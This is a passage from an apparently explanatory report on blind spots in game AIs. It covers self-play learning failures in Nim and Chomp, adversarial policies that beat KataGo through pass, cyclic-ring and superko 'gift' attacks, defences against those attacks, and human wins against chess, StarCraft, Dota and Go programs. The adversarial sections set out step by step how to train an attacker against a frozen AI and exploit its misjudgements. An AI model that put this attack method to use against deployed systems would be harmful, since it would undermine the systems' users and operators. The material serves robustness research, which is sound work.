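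This is good evidence that a late result need not prevent learning. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the change that removed parity also made credit assignment easier. In the new game, the same simple move is right in every position, and each extra counter a player takes wastes a future turn, so even a rough average over many games shows that taking fewer counters is better.

In a second test, Zhou and Riis kept ordinary five-heap Nim and replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network after the same kind of training, which supports their explanation. But the policy and value tables both reached only about 80% accuracy. A table can hold the correct answer for every position, so the remaining errors must come from training, for example from too few visits to some positions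 or from misleading labels.

The Chomp results point more strongly to the training signal. Adding the solver's moves greatly improved the same type of network, so the network could represent good moves, at least in the positions it met in its own games. Kong and colleagues suggest that ordinary self-play provides too weak a signal because the network learns from searches and results distorted by its own mistakes. They say their experiments support this explanation but do not isolate it.

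The game records show some of the distortion. On the 9×10 board, the plain program went on to win only 15 of the 487 positions that the solver classified as lost, but it lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of the positions it should have won. The second figure is an estimate from the reported totals, based on the fact that the winner and loser of a game face almost the same number of positions. If training games were similar, many winning positions were labeled as losses. Using the solver's moves corrects these errors, but it also removes the delay and any search mistakes, so the improvement does not show which of these mattered most.

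Limited training may account for some of the failures. Kong and colleagues trained each Chomp program on 7,000 games, whereas AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. Zhou and Riis tested only one main type of network in Nim, and it treated the order of the heaps as meaningful, although the order doesn't affect the game. Engineers have built networks by hand that compute parity perfectly, so a network can represent the function, and the difficulty is in learning it from examples.

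Delay and parity probably make each other worse. Longer games give players more chances to make mistakes, which produces more wrong labels. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings of digits. A network learning Go can average out many wrong labels across similar positions, but averaging helps little with parity. The main cause in Nim is therefore more likely to be that the function is hard to learn, while the evidence from Chomp favours a weak training signal.

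Two experiments would better separate the causes. One would train a seven-heap Nim network on a solver's moves, as Kong and colleagues did for Chomp. If the network still failed, late results could not be the main problem. The other would add a long series of forced, meaningless moves to the end of an easy game, which would lengthen the delay before the result without adding mistakes or changing which moves win.

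## Misread groups in Go and the programs trained to exploit them

The solvers that exposed mistakes in Nim and Chomp cannot handle full-sized Go, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find KataGo's mistakes in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their program is an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one particular opponent. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

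The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary's wins must therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo rather than from better play.

### Training against a frozen opponent

In a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it can also run KataGo's network on any position and read the priors. It has no access to the network's parameters, and KataGo does not learn during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it.

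The adversary's training resembles AlphaZero's, with two main changes. First, the adversary plays against KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from positions where it was the one to move, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Second, its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network for both sides. When the search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it picks a move at random according to the prior probabilities that KataGo's network assigns.

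This change raises the value that the adversary's search gives to traps. Suppose a move wins if KataGo ignores a threat and loses if KataGo answers it, and KataGo's policy network gives the correct answer a prior of 10%. The move wins in 90% of the adversary's simulations, so its search values the move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas a search based on the best reply would value it at −1.

Sampling from the priors models a KataGo that does not search, so it overestimates how often the real opponent will fall for a trap. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of these positions. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, which makes it impractical against an opponent with thousands of visits. They mostly used the version that samples from the priors, with 600 visits per move for the adversary. Giving the adversary more visits did not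 raise its win rate.

The adversary starts with random parameters and would lose every game against a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers trained it against increasingly strong opponents. They started with one of KataGo's early published networks and switched to a later one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest network without search, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method includes extra targets, such as which player will own each point at the end.

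### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, dead stones are not removed before scoring, so KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones, and the adversary won with its one corner. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

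KataGo's pass was a mistake by its own objective, though some observers thought it had merely learned the custom of human players, who would have agreed to remove the scattered stones. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. The mistake was easy to prevent. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against this patched version, and it found a different weakness.

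### The cyclic attack on the board

The new attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of example games, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post for players who want to try the attack, describe its stages:

1. The attacker builds a group in an area that KataGo will try to surround, often near the centre. This group has to be alive, or at least hard to capture.
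2. KataGo surrounds it. Its surrounding stones connect into a closed ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside. The ring now lies between two enemy groups and doesn't have two eyes of its own.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo could still save its stones, but it plays elsewhere, often with small slack moves.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and removes the whole ring.

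Capturing a ring of 30 stones swings the score by about 60 points, because KataGo loses 30 and the attacker gains 30. The capture also makes the attacker's inner group safe if it wasn't already. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six sample games against the patched KataGo without search, and the adversary won them by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched one. Its training used slightly under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 82% of games against KataGo at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, a setting that takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Each of these two results comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%, so the attack clearly weakens between 4,096 and 10 million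 visits, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme. KataGo's error clearly meets all three tests for a blind spot, unlike Leela's missed mate or Lee Sedol's move 78.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

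Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. *Human games* reports that he beat JBXKata005, a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS, in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with that handicap would win practically every game against any opponent.

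Pelrine also beat KataGo and another open-source program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He played only a small number of games, but other players have since used the attack successfully against programs including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so the result does not depend on Pelrine's skill or on one copy of KataGo.

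The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not practised against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even 6% against a superhuman program is high for a player that loses to amateurs. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves and was wrong about what its new opponents would play, so the low win rates do not show that the two programs are resistant. Human players could adapt to the different replies.

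### How a network might miscount a ring

In a forum post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, wrote that he suspects the error comes from a shortcut the network learned for judging whether a group is safe. The network starts somewhere on the group, follows the stones in every direction until they end, and adds up the eyes and liberties on the way. On a ring, the stones never end, so the network counts the same liberties again each time it goes round.

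For example, suppose the ring has six liberties and the group inside it has eight. Each side needs to fill the other's liberties first, so the ring will lose the race. A network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets twelve and predicts that the ring will win easily.

Wu estimates that such a shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Even when a large ring occurs, it often has enough liberties to survive, so the shortcut still gives the right answer. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings. A couple of years before the attack, Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on such groups and found that both programs misjudged them too.

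Loops also break a common rule about eyes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is false, meaning it does not protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A group in a loop can live with two eyes that are both false by this rule, a shape Go players call the two-headed dragon. Human beginners also find this shape confusing, but they usually understand it after a short explanation.

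There is less evidence from inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions differed from the original in largely the same channels. This suggests where the network processes the relevant information, but it doesn't show that the network counts the same liberties more than once. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's internals, Wu himself warns that overcounting may depend on context and be hard to trace.

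### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players online found more variants. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new network, and it won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

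In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own on later versions of KataGo. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the adversaries won.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
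| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

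For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played weakly.

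KataGo's success against old adversaries did not carry over well to new ones. The adversary that won 81% of games had never played the intermediate versions, and its training took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It tends to leave many stones in atari, one move from capture, while setting up an elongated ring. But it was nearly useless at 4,096 visits, so the defence did hinder attacks that use little computing power to train. The last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but its training took 26% of the defended program's computing power.

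For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network used by KataGo and the other affected programs with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which may cause the network to evaluate a group piece by piece and miss that it forms a loop. A vision transformer can relate distant points within a single layer. The researchers trained one through self-play until it reached about the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

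The transformer was also vulnerable, losing 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11×11. The error therefore does not require convolutions, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake, as happened with AlphaZero and the Penrose positions.

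In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu says that one reason training on examples has not removed the problem is the variety of rings. They differ in size, in the size and type of their eyes, in their liberties, and in whether the group inside is alive. A ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it, or contain another ring. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces many of them. Each adversary finds one or two combinations that work and gains nothing from finding others, so training against it does not prepare the program for the rest.

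Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their repeated contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo safe, if researchers can find attacks with less computation or if the program learns more from each one.

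### The gift attack

One of the new adversaries beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by relying on the superko rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

KataGo has a single stone that the adversary could capture, and it adds a second stone next to it. The adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but superko forbids this because it would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. One of the adversary's groups that had looked dead therefore survives. The two stones are a gift, because KataGo had no need to play there. Tseng and colleagues note that the sequence would not have benefited KataGo even without the superko rule.

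KataGo trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, so the error is not due to missing information. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. Superko almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where a different move order makes the gift harmless.

Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand against KataGo at 1 visit, but not at 256 or 512 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and that humans find it difficult to learn. The trained adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but with further search its win rate fell faster than the cyclic attacks' did. The gift attack is therefore a weaker example of a blind spot than the cyclic attack.

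### KataGo in late 2026

In February 2024, Wu added more positions to KataGo's training, taken from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack, but Tseng and colleagues still found a cyclic attack that beat the May 2024 network. In an undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because the examples can't cover every unusual combination of ring, eyes and liberties.

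KataGo also gained support for transformer networks in July 2026, and the first ones joined its public training run on 25 August. The highest-rated network on its training site is now a transformer. There appears to be no published test of the cyclic attack on these networks. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design alone prevents the attack, but KataGo's transformers are much stronger, and their training run includes cyclic positions, which the vision transformer's did not. The original adversary would probably fail against them, but past results suggest that a newly trained one might succeed.

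### A delayed benefit or an unfamiliar shape?

Saving the ring has a large benefit, since it usually decides the game, but that benefit is delayed. KataGo could protect its stones many moves before the capture, and the score does not change until the attacker removes them. Extra search also helps, as one would expect if the problem were that the capture lies too far ahead. The December 2023 network lost 65% of games to its adversary at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

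The writer Gwern, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, suggested that a horizon problem of this kind explains the gift and atari attacks. On this view, the attacks push the disaster too far ahead for the network to detect, and the network gives the critical moves such low priors that the search rarely reaches it.

Delay could greatly reduce how often KataGo's search reaches the capture. Suppose that at each of the attacker's turns, only 5% of the search's passes try the move that fills another of the ring's liberties, because the policy network gives a low probability to attacking a group it rates as safe. If KataGo's moves in between are all elsewhere, the number of passes that reach the capture falls by a factor of 20 for each liberty left to fill.

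| Liberties left to fill | Passes reaching the capture, out of 4,096 | Out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.000003 | 0.008 |

These numbers are too pessimistic, because a real search would shift its effort towards the capture after finding it, but they fit the pattern in the games. At 4,096 visits, the search would barely detect the danger until the attacker needed only one or two more moves, when it may be too late to save the ring. With ten million visits, it would detect the danger a few moves earlier, which would sometimes be early enough.

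But the calculation assumes that the network misjudges the ring. If the value network recognised that the ring was in danger, the search would not have to reach the capture. Wu makes this argument in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo solves similar life-and-death problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one. A delay of the same length without a ring does not cause the same error. Wu has also said that large capturing races and ko can be hard for programs but do not cause this failure.

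The comparison of positions that differ by one stone supports the same conclusion, because closing a ring does not necessarily delay the capture. The May 2023 network also supports it, having beaten the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, so it must have learned to recognise the danger from the board. This evidence is less decisive, because training on examples might also teach a network to anticipate a distant capture, as it did with some of AlphaZero's puzzles.

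The best explanation is that an unfamiliar shape causes the error and the delay before the capture keeps search from correcting it. Averaging the value network's estimates does not help, because the network makes the same mistake in nearly every position between the current one and the capture. KataGo also rates the game as won, which probably makes things worse and would explain the slack moves it plays while the attacker surrounds its group.

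The gift attack barely depends on delay. In reply to Gwern, Wu wrote that it involves only a blind spot, two or three moves deep, in both the policy and the value network, and no horizon effect. He had checked the network's raw outputs in these positions, and its predictions did not change when he switched to a different superko rule.

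## How human players have exploited weaknesses

Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo after learning about its weakness from the play of a trained adversarial program. Other people have beaten strong programs without such help at chess, in video games and, in July 2026, at Go. Reports of these wins tend to credit the human with finding a flaw, but the evidence often doesn't support that claim.

### What a human win has to show

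Exploiting a blind spot means targeting it deliberately. A plan announced before the game is good evidence of this, as is a manoeuvre that the player repeats because the program keeps answering it badly. The program's own estimates can also show whether it misjudged the position. KataGo rated the games it lost to the cyclic attack as won until just before the capture, whereas a program that falls behind and rates itself as behind has evaluated the position correctly.

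To count as exploiting a weakness, a win also has to be repeatable. A program that beats professionals in 99% of games will still lose some games at a public event with thousands of challengers, even if nobody has found a flaw. Lee Sedol's win with move 78 doesn't meet this standard, since he won one game of five and DeepMind never released that version of AlphaGo for others to try.

Finally, the human's win must not be due to the playing conditions. A player who would probably lose can win with a head start, or if the program is weakened or has little time. Pelrine's games are convincing partly because he won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

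### Closed positions in chess

The clearest human successes came from "anti-computer" chess. Until the late 2000s, chess programs calculated short tactical sequences far better than any person but judged long-term plans poorly. Players so aimed for closed positions, in which locked chains of pawns leave few captures or threats to calculate. In 2003, Garry Kasparov beat the program X3D Fritz this way in a 45-move game with a long time limit. Fritz moved its pieces back and forth while Kasparov slowly advanced on one side of the board.

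In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura went further and used the misjudgement of Rybka, then the leading chess program, to make it destroy its own position. He won with Black after 271 moves in an online game with three minutes per player for the whole game. He locked the pawns and gave up rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka's evaluation now put it ahead, but its extra material could not get into Black's position. Both sides shuffled their pieces for long stretches.

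Rybka then opened the position to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, and Nakamura broke through. Suppose, for illustration, that a program rates its position at +2 pawns and looks 20 single moves ahead. For the first 80 single moves without a capture or a pawn move, shuffling seems to preserve the +2. After that, every line of shuffling ends in a draw within the search, which scores 0. A pawn push that gives up a pawn and opens the position still scores about +1, so the program plays it. If the true value after the push is −3, the program has turned a draw into a loss. A program that had correctly rated the blocked position as level would have accepted the draw.

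Nakamura was clearly targeting the weakness, since he kept a three-minute game going for 271 moves. Kasparov's game shows that the method did not depend on fast play, and neither player had a head start. The error also fits the definition of a blind spot, because it affected a recognisable kind of position and searching a few moves deeper would only have changed when Rybka detected the draw.

The method stopped working for several reasons. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020. It also shrinks its evaluation as moves without a capture or pawn move accumulate, so a useless advantage diminishes before the search reaches the draw. Faster tactical play makes it harder for a human to reach a safe closed position. In 2014 Nakamura lost a four-game match to Stockfish 3–1, although an older version of Rybka advised him in two games and Stockfish started a pawn down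 in the other two. Some fortresses still mislead engines, but a fortress normally gives the defender only a draw.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which both players act continuously and see only part of the map as they gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 in December 2018, but lost a single live game to him in January 2019.

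MaNa flew a transport carrying a few strong units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army, which was advancing, turned back to defend, and the transport left. When the army set out again, MaNa sent the transport back, and the army turned back again. AlphaStar could have kept a small force at home or built aircraft to chase the transport. Each retreat delayed its attack only a little, but together they gave MaNa enough time to build the army that won the game.

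MaNa evidently noticed the reaction and used it, and the repetition within the game suggests a systematic error. But he won only once, and against a different program from the one that had beaten him. The new version had to move a camera around the map as a human does, whereas the December versions could see all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind described the new version as a prototype with only seven days of training, so some of its trouble may have come from being unfinished. Nobody outside DeepMind could test it again.

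After beating the world champions at Dota 2, OpenAI Five played any team that wanted a game from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games.

Those 42 losses were probably not all luck. The average team played only 2.3 games. If every team had played about that many, with the same 0.6% chance of winning each, the expected number of teams with two or more wins would be about 0.15. But the 29 teams won 13 games beyond their first wins. Some teams must have had a much better chance than others, although persistent teams also had more opportunities. The more successful teams may have found a weakness or may just have been very good at Dota 2, and the totals do not show which. Showing a blind spot would require the same tactic to work for several teams of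 ordinary strength.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

The most prominent recent human win is Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 victory over KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. Shin, the world's top-ranked Go player, took Black with two handicap stones, and White received only half a point of komi. Most reports put his head start at 18 or 18.5 points.

The time rules also favoured Shin. According to *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수* in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, he had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the organisers stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns.

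Before the match, Shin told reporters that his chances of winning were below 10% in a fighting game and 60% to 70% if he reached the endgame, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He came close to denying that he was looking for a blind spot, saying that clever moves could lure an AI into mistakes in AlphaGo's time but that a player now had to meet it with skill.

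Shin had practised against an AI of similar strength. The newspaper quotes him as saying that he lost every two-stone game at first and then began to win more. International Business Times's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* instead reports that he had never won a two-stone game in practice. The newspaper's account is probably more reliable because it quotes Shin directly, but neither account gives the number of games.

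### The three games

In the first game KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to Black's corner stone from three spaces away. The reporter Son Min-ho quotes Shin's estimate that the move may have lost KataGo a point. But it made Shin's month of preparation useless, and he never settled into the game. Around move 103 he tried to split White's groups in the centre and on the lower side, and the win probability turned in White's favour for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 28.8 points behind.

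Early in the second game, Shin and KataGo played a joseki, a standard corner sequence, of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less to contest. The Korea JoongAng Daily says that KataGo opened with it, while Yangcheng Evening News and International Business Times say that Shin steered the game into it. Either way, Shin knew the sequence and played it without a mistake.

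Then, at move 102, he broke his own rule by cutting White's large central group in two instead of connecting his stones and waiting. His win probability dipped to 89% during the fight that followed, according to International Business Times, but he kept his lead and won by 4.5 points. He had a five-hour allowance, and he said afterwards that he would not have made the cut, which was the decisive move, if he had been short of time.

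In the third game, KataGo started with a different corner move. Shin spent 2 minutes 25 seconds on his reply and chose the less familiar of two options. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that games in the other line had always gone much the same way and that his win rate had been very high. A player exploiting a known weakness would normally have repeated that line. Shin said he wanted a new path, and he liked his position after the opening.

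Shin avoided trouble for the rest of the game. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수* quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang as saying that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in an upper-right fight to keep the position simple. By about move 80 he had a huge area running from the top to the centre, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korean newspapers put his win probability at 99% throughout, while The Korea Times says it never fell below 95%. Shin found this style hard work. In Ryu (2026), *AI로 AI 잡았다*, he describes entirely giving up his own way of playing and defending only in order to win.

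The scores show how much of his head start Shin used. The calculation below starts from a lead of 18.5 points and counts only his moves.

| Game | Final margin for Shin | Net points lost | Loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.8 (estimate at resignation) | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | +11.5 | 7 | 0.06 |

KataGo gained points on Shin in every game. Over 130 moves, he could lose an average of 0.14 points per move without using up an 18.5-point lead, and he stayed within that limit in two games.

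### Which moves did KataGo undervalue?

This match would be a natural place to look for a blind spot in KataGo for moves with small or delayed benefits. The fullest discussion of the match is game designer Frank Lantz's interview with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who had commented on the games, published in August 2026. Morse does not name any type of move that KataGo undervalued. Asked whether the adversarial weakness described in the previous section had played a part, he says it had not "at all". No other source on the match shows that a small or delayed benefit decided a game.

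Morse, however, says that strong programs usually beat professionals through a long series of tiny gains, with the human losing a tenth or a fifth of a point at a time on moves that nobody would call mistakes. He thinks Shin calculated better in all three games, but that KataGo is better at judging positions. For example, Shin could read out two lines and see that he would win by seven points in one and eight or nine in the other, without knowing which was which. The table fits this view, since the small differences added up in KataGo's favour even in the games it lost.

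Morse also describes finding a clever move that gained two points in a game that KataGo had played against itself. He assumed that the program had overlooked this delayed benefit about 50 moves earlier, but search records from the person who had run the game showed that it had predicted the move all along. According to Morse, KataGo played into the line anyway because that was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it suggests that inferring a blind spot from the moves alone is risky.

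KataGo's estimates in the match also correctly showed it losing throughout the third game and nearly all of the second, and it lost both.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, does not appear to have published an analysis of the match. Morse talked with him during it but does not report what he said about KataGo's play. In the earlier Go Magic interview, Wu discusses circular groups and complicated capturing races. He also says that on 9×9 boards KataGo kept changing its preferred lines and refuting its own play, so he trained a separate network for that size for several months. Even that network gives many side variations a win rate of around 70%, although the correct result of each must be a win, a loss or a tie. None of these weaknesses involves a quiet move that is slightly better than the alternatives, and nobody has connected them with Shin's wins.

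Morse thinks KataGo still makes mistakes. He recalls that Shin, commenting on his own championship games, occasionally rejected KataGo's recommended move as an error. Morse does not describe those positions, though they would be worth collecting.

### What Shin did exploit

Shin's plan did use the fact that KataGo's evaluations assume two players of equal strength. A complicated fight and a simple exchange may look equally good on that assumption, but a human playing against KataGo will lose more points in the fight. Suppose Shin leads by 15 points. If he fights, he expects to lose 12 points by the end, with a standard deviation of 12. If he simplifies, he gives up 3 points at once and expects to lose 6 more, with a standard deviation of 5. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, fighting gives him a 60% chance of winning and simplifying gives him 88%, even though KataGo would rate simplifying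 as 3 points worse.

The long joseki worked in a similar way. A corner full of difficult tactics should favour the stronger calculator, and Morse suggests this is why KataGo entered it. But Shin had memorised the answers, many of them from KataGo itself, and KataGo has no information about what its opponent has studied. In both cases, the best move in theory differed from the best move against Shin, which is a different problem from misjudging the position.

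After the match Shin said that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect. "Even when it is behind," he said, "it doesn't take desperate risks." Kyunghyang Shinmun's fuller version shows that he meant gambles that lower the program's own win probability. KataGo did start fights, and for a while in the second game Shin thought he might lose. His point was that it did not try moves that were objectively bad but hard for a human to answer. This caution follows from how the program values a distant defeat, as the discussion of lost positions showed.

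KataGo has a handicap mode that remedies this, but it may have been switched off. The forum post *KataGo new run* (2020) explains how the mode is trained. In a small share of self-play games, one side searches much more than the other but starts at a disadvantage, and an input to the network indicates which side it is playing. The network learns that aggressive play works for the side with more search and solid play for the side with less. In a handicap game, KataGo can then play as if its opponent searched less than it does.

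Morse thinks that the organisers had turned down KataGo's handicap mode, and that KataGo might have won the second game with it. But the odd approach move in the first game looked so much like handicap play that he assumed the mode was on, and he calls the move extremely unlikely without it. The sponsors plan to hold the match every year, and Morse says they may switch on both handicap mode and thinking during the opponent's turn next time. If Shin's method still worked with handicap mode on, the lack of that mode could not explain its success.

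### Handicap, time, practice and luck

The handicap is the simplest explanation for the result. With normal komi Shin would have started roughly level, and with net losses of 7, 14 and 47 points he would have lost all three games. He would have played an even game differently, though. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he could hardly win one by defending and would have to return to his usual fighting style to create complications. He also said before the match that humans cannot beat AI on even terms.

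Two stones had not been enough for most professionals, however. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals at that handicap, and slightly fewer against the very best. Those games are casual and allow one minute a move. The human's thinking time seems to matter a great deal. The forum user xela (2026), in *Code Name*, tallied seven games from April 2026 in which professionals had five minutes each plus three periods of 30 seconds. The professionals lost the only game at three stones, on time, and won the only game at four. They won one of three games at five stones and both games at six. Shin had 60 times as much main time, though the comparison is rough because the AI and the players were different.

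KataGo's time limit probably mattered less. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the program could evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation means one pass of the search, that is more than six times the 4,096 visits at which Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Still, Morse says people who ran KataGo at home for longer found different moves during the fight in the second game, so a longer search might have changed that game, though not which player was stronger.

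Human players have also improved, which is part of the explanation. Professionals have trained with programs like KataGo for a decade, and Park told The Korea Times that without this training even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Shin's play, particularly his memorised joseki, supports this view. The match cannot measure how much players have improved, because no earlier top player faced this version of KataGo with the same rules and preparation.

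Three games are also too few to rule out luck. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game wins at least two of three about 2.8% of the time, compared with 22% for a player with a 30% chance and 50% for a player with an even chance. Shin's result makes a 10% chance doubtful but is consistent with a wide range of higher chances. He said he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

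Shin's win therefore suggests that a top human with preparation and plenty of time can now hold an 18-point lead against KataGo. It is not evidence of a blind spot, because Shin targeted a general limitation, that KataGo does not adapt to its opponent, and the generous conditions are enough to explain why this worked.

### Ke Jie's "pretend to be an idiot"

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed to know a method that wins without a handicap. The only report appears to be a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news site ifeng, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which describes one of his livestreams. Ke said that players can now beat the strongest AIs by pretending to be an idiot. The human plays messy, apparently senseless moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. He said that a human could win this way even after giving the program nine stones. In his account,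 researchers first used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and people then learned to copy it.

The details closely match the cyclic attack on KataGo, including the weak adversary and the nine-stone handicap. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* likewise describes Pelrine's winning moves as "absurd". This is good evidence for the core of Ke's claim as it applies to older programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* also includes positions in which the KataGo network under attack failed to find the right move even with a billion visits.

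Ke's explanation is less convincing, because senseless play by itself loses and the attack depends on the ring. The post also cites no games against a current program. Morse says the well-known version of the attack would now fail against KataGo, though he expects that other weaknesses exist.

Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick when he lost to it 0–3 in 2017. This is plausible because many programs of similar design shared the weakness, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody can check.

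## Methods for detecting blind spots in game programs

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, unlike AlphaGo, are available for anyone to search for errors. Training an adversary, as Wang and colleagues did, works well but needs a lot of computing power. Most other methods need less. They differ in what they require and in whether they can find errors that are small, delayed or both.

### Why match results are weak evidence

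The usual test of a change to a program is a match. Suppose the old version wins 50% of its games against a fixed opponent and the new one wins 51%. To detect the difference, each version has to play this many games:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

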